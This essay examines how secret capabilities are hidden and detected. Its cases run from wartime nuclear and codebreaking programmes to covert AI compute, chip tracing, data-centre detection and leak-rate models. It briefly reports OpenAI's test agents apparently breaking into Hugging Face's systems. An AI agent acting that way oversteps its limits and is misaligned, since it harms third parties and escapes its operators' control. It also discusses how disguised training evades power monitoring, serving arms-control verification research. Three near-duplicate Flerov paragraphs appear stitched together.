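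The volunteers certified the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claimed a broader version. They certified nothing about Claude. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but outsiders cannot measure either contribution. They also cannot tell how many attempts failed or how good the model is at anything else. Its abilities may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

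In December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still had not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president said the institute had written the rules "in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

It is unclear how far Anthropic itself chose to make this disclosure. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof late on a Sunday and messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce". Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that Thursday, and Alpöge published on Friday. The published accounts do not give Amodei's reply, and the company did not comment. The timing suggests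 that the purpose was not to raise the share price at the sale, though a dramatic claim just beforehand might have caused legal trouble.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, containing figures that AI companies usually guard as trade secrets. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text they have not seen in training. The measure is log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the second, and so on:

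log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking mathematical results began to appear with a model that scored about 0.76. He expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that scored 0.76, and would be about 50% for a model scoring between 0.70 and 0.68.

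Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He considered this less important than persuading the industry to agree on limits. Under his proposal, companies would not train models past a certain score until they had reached a set milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. In the inequality, B is the value of such an agreement, and p depends on whether other companies trust the measure. OpenAI kept q low by publishing the scores without the methods that produced them. A common limit would also restrain its competitors, so the company was not necessarily acting against its own interests.

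Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code and outsiders do not have the models. Microsoft, which has access to the test set, reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This allows a direct comparison between the two companies, as thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but it is not an independent check on OpenAI's measurements. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company measured the scores. The same article mentions the possible cause that OpenAI divided text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.

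Even accurate scores would be an incomplete measure of capability. They show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress came from training after the prediction stage, including teaching models to reason step by step, and Pachocki admitted that perplexity does not measure such reasoning. A rival government that relied on these scores alone would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025.

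### When only the public is surprised

Specialists or rivals often know part of a secret before the public does. Aviation journalists had written about stealth research in the 1970s, before the Pentagon tightened its secrecy. Some of the mathematics behind the F-117's shape came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who had published it openly in Moscow in 1962. In a more extreme case, an American soldier, James Hall, sold documents about Canopy Wing to East German intelligence in the 1980s, and they reached Moscow while the American public knew nothing about the programme. Green and Long's reasoning supports the decision to hide it from the Soviet Union, but the secrecy stopped serving that purpose once Hall had sold the documents.

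A rumour can be enough to make a rival react. OpenAI said it took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it. Those researchers were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and announced its solution first. Buckmaster said OpenAI had followed the same route as he and Alpöge. Some people accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had entered into its tools, which the company strongly denied. Either way, OpenAI announced first because it learned of Alpöge and Buckmaster's progress before they had published.

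The Riemann announcement surprised specialists as well as the public, although they had some warning. Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the problem with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Months before Alpöge's announcement, a few mathematicians had also seen a 900-page draft of a different proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Others are still checking that draft. The leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance of anyone solving another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026.

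The best evidence of who already knew about a capability is what people did before the announcement. If a rival had started building a countermeasure or moved its researchers to the same problem, it already knew enough to act, so announcing the capability would give away little more.

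## How outsiders detect a secret programme

Outsiders can detect a secret programme even if nobody inside it has talked, announced it or demonstrated a result. A programme needs people, materials, energy and space, and these needs leave traces from which outsiders can infer that it exists. If a programme were hidden in a salt mine, for example, outsiders could still notice a new power line, large orders for electronic parts, and a group of mathematicians all on leave from the same university.

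### Kinds of signature

Signatures fall into four rough groups, and each tends to show something different about a programme.

| Kind | Examples | What outsiders can often infer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Heat, radioactivity, construction, power use, wreckage | Existence, location and scale |
| Commercial | Purchases, permits, customs records, calls for bids | Scale, and sometimes purpose |
| Human | Recruitment, specialists who move away, local gossip | Existence and field of work |
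| Informational | Papers that stop appearing, network traffic, intrusions into other computers | Purpose, and sometimes capability |

Some traces belong to more than one group. An army that buys from private companies has to tell them what it wants, so its calls for bids are both commercial and informational traces. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used thousands of calls for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 to work out its priorities for AI in command, surveillance and targeting.

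The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears when there is a secret programme than when there isn't. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular mine hides a code-breaking machine, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that new power lines are twice as common at mines with such machines as at ordinary ones. Seeing a new power line then doubles the odds to 2 to 99, which is still only about 2%. If the analyst then finds a purchase that is 50 times as common at secret sites, the odds rise to 100 to 99, or about even. This multiplication is valid only if the two clues are independent. A new power line and a high electricity bill, for example, both indicate heavy power use, so the second adds little evidence.

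### Flerov and the missing papers, 1942

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, without a neutron hitting them. They published a short note in an American journal and expected foreign physicists to respond. By early 1942 Flerov was an air force lieutenant stationed at Voronezh, where he went to the university library to see whether anyone had followed up the discovery.

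In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to a 1940 paper he had co-written on spontaneous fission, and found none. He also noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from the American journals and that the leading nuclear physicists were not publishing on other subjects either. In April he wrote to Stalin that this silence was the best proof of vigorous work abroad, and urged him to start a Soviet bomb project.

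In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, and correctly inferred that the research had become secret. American physicists had been withholding their papers since 1940, at first by voluntary agreement, to keep useful results from Germany. Many physicists had also left their laboratories to work on radar, which could have reduced publication, but would not so easily explain why an entire subject that had filled the journals two years earlier had disappeared.

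Flerov could infer the probable purpose of the American work from the missing papers, but not its scale or method. The Soviet government approved a small uranium programme in September 1942, but it is unclear how much his letter contributed, because Soviet spies had already sent Moscow documents about British work on the bomb. His method also worked only because physicists had published freely before the war. American censors let newspapers near Hanford report local land disputes to avoid creating a similarly conspicuous silence.

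### Air samples and the Soviet test, 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers that trapped dust from the air. One of the papers was radioactive enough to trigger an alarm. The US Air Force had already had more than 100 such alarms and had attributed them to natural causes, so it sent more aircraft to collect samples.

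In the laboratory, chemists found the fresh remains of split atoms. They could estimate when the explosion had happened because different radioactive substances decay at different speeds. Suppose an explosion produces equal amounts of two substances, one with a half-life of four days and the other with a half-life of twelve. After twelve days, one-eighth of the first and half of the second remain. A chemist who finds four times as much of the second as of the first can therefore date the explosion to twelve days earlier. The real analysis used several substances and pointed to a plutonium explosion at the end of August.

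A panel led by Vannevar Bush reviewed the evidence and agreed that it came from an atomic explosion. Truman announced the finding on 23 September. The Soviet news agency replied two days later that workers had been doing large-scale blasting for construction, and added that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947.

A mixture of fresh fission products in the air is one of the strongest signs of a secret nuclear programme, since no natural process produces it. But it appeared only after the Soviet programme had succeeded. American intelligence analysts had not learned enough from the preceding years of construction, and had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

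### The U-2, 1960

The CIA began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Soviet radar operators tracked the flights from the start, and Moscow protested privately. But Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach an aircraft at about 70,000 feet. Neither government told its citizens about the flights, because the Americans wanted to continue them and the Soviet leaders did not want to admit that they could not stop them.

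On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. American officials said a weather research aircraft had strayed across the border after its pilot reported oxygen trouble. They assumed the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced that his forces had shot down an American plane, but did not reveal until 7 May that they had captured Powers alive and recovered much of the aircraft. Eisenhower then took responsibility for the flights, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

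The Soviet military had nearly four years of radar evidence, but the public could not have checked it. A live pilot and a wrecked spy plane were much harder to dispute. The Soviet government held back this evidence to let American officials commit themselves to a false story first.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems that had taken place from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by operating computers, had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. The company published a technical report on the incident in August.

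OpenAI had been testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. Hugging Face could see the effects of an intrusion in its own systems but needed OpenAI's records to establish the cause. To explain the intrusion, OpenAI had to acknowledge that it was testing a more capable model than any it had released. The public learned about the model and one of its capabilities through this accident.

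This informational signature was ambiguous until OpenAI came forward, because a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would have seemed a more likely explanation than a company's test. An unreleased model leaves no such trace if it never interacts with anyone else's computers, so outsiders cannot rely on incidents like this one.

### Counting chips

Outsiders have a better chance of finding the computers a model runs on than the model itself. A company or government that trains a large model needs thousands of specialised chips, and somebody has to make, sell, house, power and cool them. Much of the research on tracing these chips concerns international agreements to limit AI, because a government would not sign such an agreement unless it could detect cheating by the other signatories.

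In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing agreements that restrict dangerous AI. They divided enforcement into three tasks: keeping new chips under control, preventing forbidden work at monitored sites, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. They expected the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI came to require less compute.

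The study, published in July 2026, used data from the research organisation Epoch AI on 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and about 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

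A hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips, but there may be no such cluster, because the missing chips could be spread among hundreds of ordinary businesses whose purchases nobody has recorded publicly. Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only about three million chips, or 15% of the world's total, though it deliberately left out smaller sites.

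In chip accounting, inspectors would count AI chips at the factories and follow them to their buyers. This is easier because very few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, only three companies produce the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred chip accounting to searching for data centres because they doubted that a search would find them reliably.

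Chip smuggling is the most obvious weakness in outsiders' ability to detect a secret programme. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations documented nearly 300,000, so more than half of the middle estimate is inferred from undocumented smuggling.

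Smuggled chips can show up in public records at their destination, because builders who avoid another country's export controls do not always conceal their buildings. The Decoder described a Bloomberg investigation that found plans for 39 data centres in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips of types that American companies may not sell to China, and did not explain where the chips would come from.

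### Finding the buildings

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only about 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so an analyst who sees such a site in a satellite photograph has good reason to examine it more closely.

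Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four sizes and assumed at first that nobody was trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large outdoor plant | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Poor |
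| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Very poor |

The 10,000-chip boundary comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to identify data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

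Analysts usually combine images with other evidence. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers also use land-use maps and gas turbine permits. When the AI company xAI built its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, it put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A site that generates its own power may not show up in an electricity company's records, but its turbines are visible in photographs and usually need permits.

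Satellite images also help check what companies say about sites they have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's earlier Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In both cases, the activity visible from above did not match the commercial announcements, so press releases would have misled outsiders about the sites' progress.

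Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary warehouse. Most offices and shops use far less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand hardly changes. But demand is also steady at aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and some could draw as much as 500 MW each. Investigators would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government would not allow.

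More detailed measurements can indicate what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe clamped around a chip's power cable distinguished model training from other work with 97% accuracy. Another method used the chip's own power readings and other internal data, and identified training 98.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases when someone deliberately disguised the work. Both methods require access to the hardware. Detecting training from a whole-building meter is harder, and the study tested this only on simulated data centres.

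Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms if investigators used it on enough buildings. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A test that wrongly flags 3% of innocent sites would produce 30 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres, and inspectors could visit those sites in a few months. Among 20,000 data centres of all sizes it would produce 600, not counting any from the millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power as a small AI cluster.

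Informants can help inspectors decide where to look. An electrician, for example, might report that a warehouse has far more power cables than it needs. Several of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers, interview employees or track where AI researchers work. Informants are also less useful for finding small sites, which employ fewer people and buy from fewer suppliers.

### The power needed for a million chips

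A simple calculation shows how large the biggest hidden cluster would have to be. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. (The figure of 10 MW for 10,000 chips rounds this down.) So:

100,000 chips × 1.3 kilowatts = 130 MW

1,000,000 chips × 1.3 kilowatts = 1,300 MW, or 1.3 gigawatts

The largest American cryptocurrency mines can draw about 500 MW. A million H100s in one place would need more than two and a half times that, not counting cooling. A site of that size would need a grid connection or its own power station, and analysts would easily notice either one.

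Power use is a weaker sign of a secret site when the chips are newer. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, the same compute would need about a quarter of the power, or some 320 MW for a million H100-equivalents. A site drawing that much would still be very large, but the largest cryptocurrency mines can draw more. The chips could also be split among several buildings, although a training run spread over many sites has to move a lot of data between them.

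### How much could a covert project hide?

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate this for a government that cheats on a treaty. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Each country would inspect the other's data centres, but the agreement would be worth little if either could train a dangerous model somewhere else.

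In a supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The middle estimate was at one point 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which did not allow for the chance that someone would discover the project later. One branch of the scenario uses a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

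Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators would miss 1.5% of the chips. This is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a pessimistic case than to a middle estimate. Alexander helped write Plan A and is sympathetic to it. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. That figure describes where chips normally are, and a government planning to cheat might move some of them.

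These shares are much smaller than the 5% or so of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave untraced (a million of the 20.2 million in their data), mostly because the assumptions differ. Their figure reflects what researchers can trace today from mostly public information, whereas Plan A assumes that governments would declare their chips, open the makers' sales records and use their intelligence agencies. Plan A also assumes a much larger world stock, about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Its shares would then amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so both estimates allow for a hidden cluster of around a million.

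Plan A does not expect a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents to win a race quickly. In its scenario, about half of the world's compute goes into AI research, so the project would have one two-hundredth as much as everyone else combined. According to Alexander, Plan A calculated that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Some readers doubted this, because the plan would require companies to publish their research, and a covert project could read it. The authors replied that the treaty would steer companies towards progress that comes from more chips, which a covert project could not copy. They were also very confident that by 2040 new technology, such as lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing confidential data, would let governments rule out a covert project. They thought investigators would very probably discover a project of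 this size even without such technology, but they were less sure of that. Any estimate of how long it would take depends heavily on how much AI progress comes from better methods rather than more compute.

### Research that needs few chips

The case for detecting secret AI projects by their hardware assumes that powerful AI needs a lot of hardware. If a small team found a much more efficient way to train a model, it might need only a few hundred chips, and satellite images and power records would be almost useless. Proposed limits on training are already low enough to raise this problem. The strictest agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would require governments to monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, but satellite searches start to fail when a cluster is as small as about 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times that threshold.

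Whether outsiders could detect a banned training run depends on how many arithmetic operations an agreement allows. The strictest of the proposals bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, 100 chips could reach that limit in about 290 days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take 10,000 chips about eight years to reach, or 100,000 chips about 290 days. Outsiders would therefore have a fair chance of detecting a serious violation of the looser limit, but would probably miss a violation of the strict one.

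*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes one contributor's argument that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. People have been free to look for them for years, and a treaty would not obviously make them more common. This suggests that hardware will remain a useful sign of a secret programme for some time. It is weaker evidence that hardware will always be one, because ordinary improvements in methods and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given result every year, even without a breakthrough.

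Flerov's method of looking for missing publications would not help much in detecting a small AI project. The physicists' silence about nuclear fission stood out to him because they had recently been publishing openly. The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so another unpublished result would look normal. Outsiders trying to discover a project with twenty researchers and a hundred chips would mostly have to rely on one of the researchers talking.

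## How long a large secret can last

The chance that somebody will reveal a secret depends on how many people know it, how long they have to keep it and how likely each of them is to give it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, combined these quantities in a formula to work out whether a very large plot, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed hidden. The formula does not depend on what the secret is, so it should apply just as well to a weapons programme or an AI model.

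### Grimes's model

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small probability p of exposing it in any one year, deliberately or by accident. This p is the leak rate. Grimes's reasoning then runs as follows:

- One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p.
- If people act independently, all N of them keep it for a year with probability (1 − p)^N.
- At least one of them exposes it during the year with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.
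- Grimes used this last figure as the rate of a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is r a year, the chance that nothing happens in t years is exp(−rt), where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

The chance of exposure by year t is therefore:

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out. One was PRISM, the NSA programme that Edward Snowden exposed. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them. In the third, Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI's laboratory revealed that many of its forensic tests were unsound. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives a minimum value for p:

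p = 1 − (1 − (ln 2)/t)^(1/N)

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest value of p, 4.09 in a million. According to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), he also deliberately overestimated the headcounts and durations, because larger numbers give a smaller p, which favours the conspirators.

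For the Moon landings, Grimes took N to be NASA's peak workforce of 411,000. With p at 4.09 in a million, the chance that at least one of them exposes the secret in a given year is about 0.814. The chance of exposure reaches 95% after 3.68 years, when exp(−0.814t) equals 0.05.

Grimes also concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", but his own formula does not support this. With 1,000 people and the same p, the chance of exposure is only 4% after ten years and takes about 170 years to reach 50%. His conclusion depends on treating a secret as failed once its chance of exposure passes 5%, which is a very strict standard.

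### The error in the rate

Grimes's formula multiplies t by a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Even at that maximum, the chance of exposure takes ln 20 years, or almost exactly three years, to reach 95%, so the formula allows no secret to reach 95% sooner, even if everyone on Earth knows it. If ten million people knew a secret, about 41 of them would expose it in the first year at his leak rate, yet the formula gives only a 63% chance that it comes out in that year.

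The mistake is to use the probability of at least one exposure in a year as if it were the average number of exposures. The average number is N × p, which has no upper limit. A plain Poisson model uses that rate instead:

1 − exp(−Npt)

With this version, the 411,000 NASA employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 1.78 years, less than half of Grimes's figure. For a workforce of 130,000, the peak size of the Manhattan Project, over three years, the two calculations are:

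Grimes: 1 − exp(−3 × 0.412) = 71%

Plain Poisson: 1 − exp(−3 × 0.532) = 80%

For a secret shared by 50 people over five years, both versions of the model give about a 0.1% chance of exposure. The error hardly matters for small groups, because two people are very unlikely to expose the same secret in the same year. Strictly, p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, should change too. Fitting the plain model to PRISM gives a p of 3.85 in a million, which lowers the 80% chance of exposure to 78%.

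Critics mostly noticed a different error. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers die off, and his graphs showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling after a few decades, because he had applied the latest, smallest number of keepers to the whole period. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the error by adding up the risk year by year. In one of its examples, 5,000 people know a secret and their number halves every ten years. With the correction, the chance of exposure rises towards about 30% and stays there, instead of peaking at 12% and then declining. The correction did not remove the upper limit on the rate.

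### Who counts as knowing the secret

Any version of the model needs a value for N, the number of people who know the secret, and the number of employees is often a very poor estimate of it. For PRISM, Grimes used 30,000, the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that this included the janitors, and that the number who knew might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the leak rate was about 409 in a million, a hundred times Grimes's estimate.

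Grimes considered his large headcounts a cautious choice. They are cautious for a plot said to involve every NASA employee, but not for a small team whose members all know exactly what they are building. The leak rate for such a team should be based only on people who know a secret, not on everyone in their organisation. At 409 in a million, a team of 50 has about a 10% chance of exposure over five years, compared with 0.1% at the rate based on large headcounts.

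The Manhattan Project's result depends just as heavily on whom one counts. If 2,000 people understood that they were building an atomic bomb, the plain model gives a 2% chance of exposure in three years. With the peak workforce of 130,000, the chance is 80%. It is over 99% if everyone who worked on the project at some time, about 485,000 people, is counted for the whole period. Because of compartmentalisation, the figure of 2,000 is the most relevant to keeping the project's purpose secret, but a welder at Oak Ridge could still have revealed that the plant existed, so each fact the Army was hiding needs a separate N.

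Counting only the participants can also make N too small. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, draws on the philosopher M Dentith's argument that in all three of Grimes's cases the person who exposed the secret had not been part of the plot. Whitehurst had not falsified any tests, and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, learned of it through his job at the Public Health Service. N should therefore include everyone in a position to find out, which is even harder to estimate.

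### Leaks that expose nothing

Grimes assumed that a single leak is enough to end a secret, but in two of his own cases earlier disclosures had not ended the secret. Hagen describes how Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden did, but they did not have documents to prove it, as Snowden did.

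The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout the study. Buxtun tried several times to draw attention to the study before he succeeded in 1972. A group that included another Public Health Service employee, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial condemning it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but it had no effect.

The Manhattan Project shows how much more often people leak a secret than expose it. Its security staff recorded more than 1,500 leaks, mostly careless remarks. Even if 130,000 people had worked there for the full three years, that would be about 3,800 leaks per million people per year, more than 900 times Grimes's p. In the formula, p has to be the chance that a person exposes the secret convincingly to a particular audience, so it will be much lower for the public than for a foreign government that can check what it hears.

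Grimes acknowledged that his formula leaves out detection by outsiders. Hagen thinks a fake Moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. At Grimes's leak rate, a secret kept by 300 people would take more than 2,400 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. But Soviet astronomers tracked the flight and had a strong motive to report a fraud, so a low risk of leaks would not have been enough to keep the hoax secret.

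### The secrets that are missing from the sample

Grimes estimated p from exposed secrets because he could not study undiscovered ones. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to the belief that all toupees look bad, which people hold because they do not notice the good ones.

The bias can be large. Suppose that 100 programmes each have 1,000 people who know the secret, and each is due to run for ten years. Five programmes are exposed, each at the end of its fifth year. A researcher who knows only about those five, and who assumes as Grimes did that each had an even chance of exposure by then, would estimate p at about 140 in a million. Someone who knew about all 100 would count five exposures in 975,000 person-years, or about 5 in a million, so the researcher's estimate would be 27 times too high.

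Grimes recognised that this might be a problem but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. The two errors do push p in opposite directions, but nobody can tell which is larger without knowing how many secrets are still hidden.

Hagen's attempt at a decisive refutation is less convincing. He argues that the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years, not 25, because it was unethical from its start in 1932, and that 6,700 people keeping a secret for four decades is enough to defeat Grimes's conclusion. Forty years is the right figure to use, since the question is how long people kept quiet, not when the study became unethical. But it lowers the estimated leak rate, p, only to 2.6 in a million per person per year, and a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would still reach a 95% chance of exposure in about 4.6 years. The precedent does refute the claim that a secret shared by a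 few thousand people must come out quickly. Even at Grimes's original leak rate, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

Secrets that governments kept for decades and then released provide a partial check on the bias, because historians know about them even though nobody exposed them.

| Secret | In operation from | First official release | Years | People who knew |
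|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | 1941 | 1974 | 33 | Up to several thousand |
| Colossus | 1943 | 1975 | 32 | Small group; number unknown |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970 | 1997 | 27 | Unknown, probably few |
| CORONA satellites | 1960 | 1995 | 35 | Unknown |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 1961 | 1992 | 31 | Unknown |

### Ultra and Colossus

Ultra was the British code name for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers of the Second World War. From the spring of 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, were reading these ciphers on an unprecedented scale. History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra* says the staff there grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the start of 1944.

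British officials relaxed the ban on mentioning Ultra in spring 1974, according to *Ultra revelations*, and Frederick Winterbotham, who had helped to distribute the intelligence, published *The Ultra Secret* that year. He wrote from memory, and a review published by the CIA called his book "a prolific source of misinformation". Parts of the secret had leaked earlier. David Kahn's history of codebreaking briefly mentioned Bletchley Park in 1967, and John Cairncross, who worked there during the war, had given decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. But the Soviets did not publish them, and the public learned almost nothing.

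If 7,000 people knew about Ultra for 33 years, Grimes's lowest estimate of the leak rate gives about a 39% chance that none of them would expose it. British Heritage's *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000) gives a total of 12,000 people, which lowers the chance to about 20%. With either total, it is unsurprising that the secret survived. At Grimes's highest estimate, which comes from the FBI case, the chance would be practically zero unless very few of the staff understood what they were working on.

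Adding one long-kept secret, Ultra, to Grimes's sample also indicates how sensitive his estimate is to missing cases. His three secrets had three exposures in about 350,000 person-years, or 8.6 per million. Ultra adds up to 231,000 person-years and no exposures, which lowers the rate by 40%, to 5.2 per million. The headcounts are too rough for either rate to be reliable.

Colossus was an electronic computer that Bletchley Park used to break the Lorenz cipher, which protected messages between senior German commanders. The engineer Tommy Flowers and his team at the Post Office had the first one working in December 1943. Forces News reports that many of the experts who helped build it did not know what it was until it was installed. Flowers's head of division did not know about his work for Bletchley, so Flowers had to report directly to the director of the Post Office research station.

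In 1972 the computer scientist Brian Randell asked the government to declassify Colossus. It refused, but promised to write an official history and keep that secret too. In October 1975 it released photographs with captions that confirmed the machine's existence and some of its features. This allowed Randell to interview several of the machine's builders, as he explained in *The COLOSSUS* (1980). Many had deliberately tried to forget their wartime work, and they still could not discuss what the machine was for.

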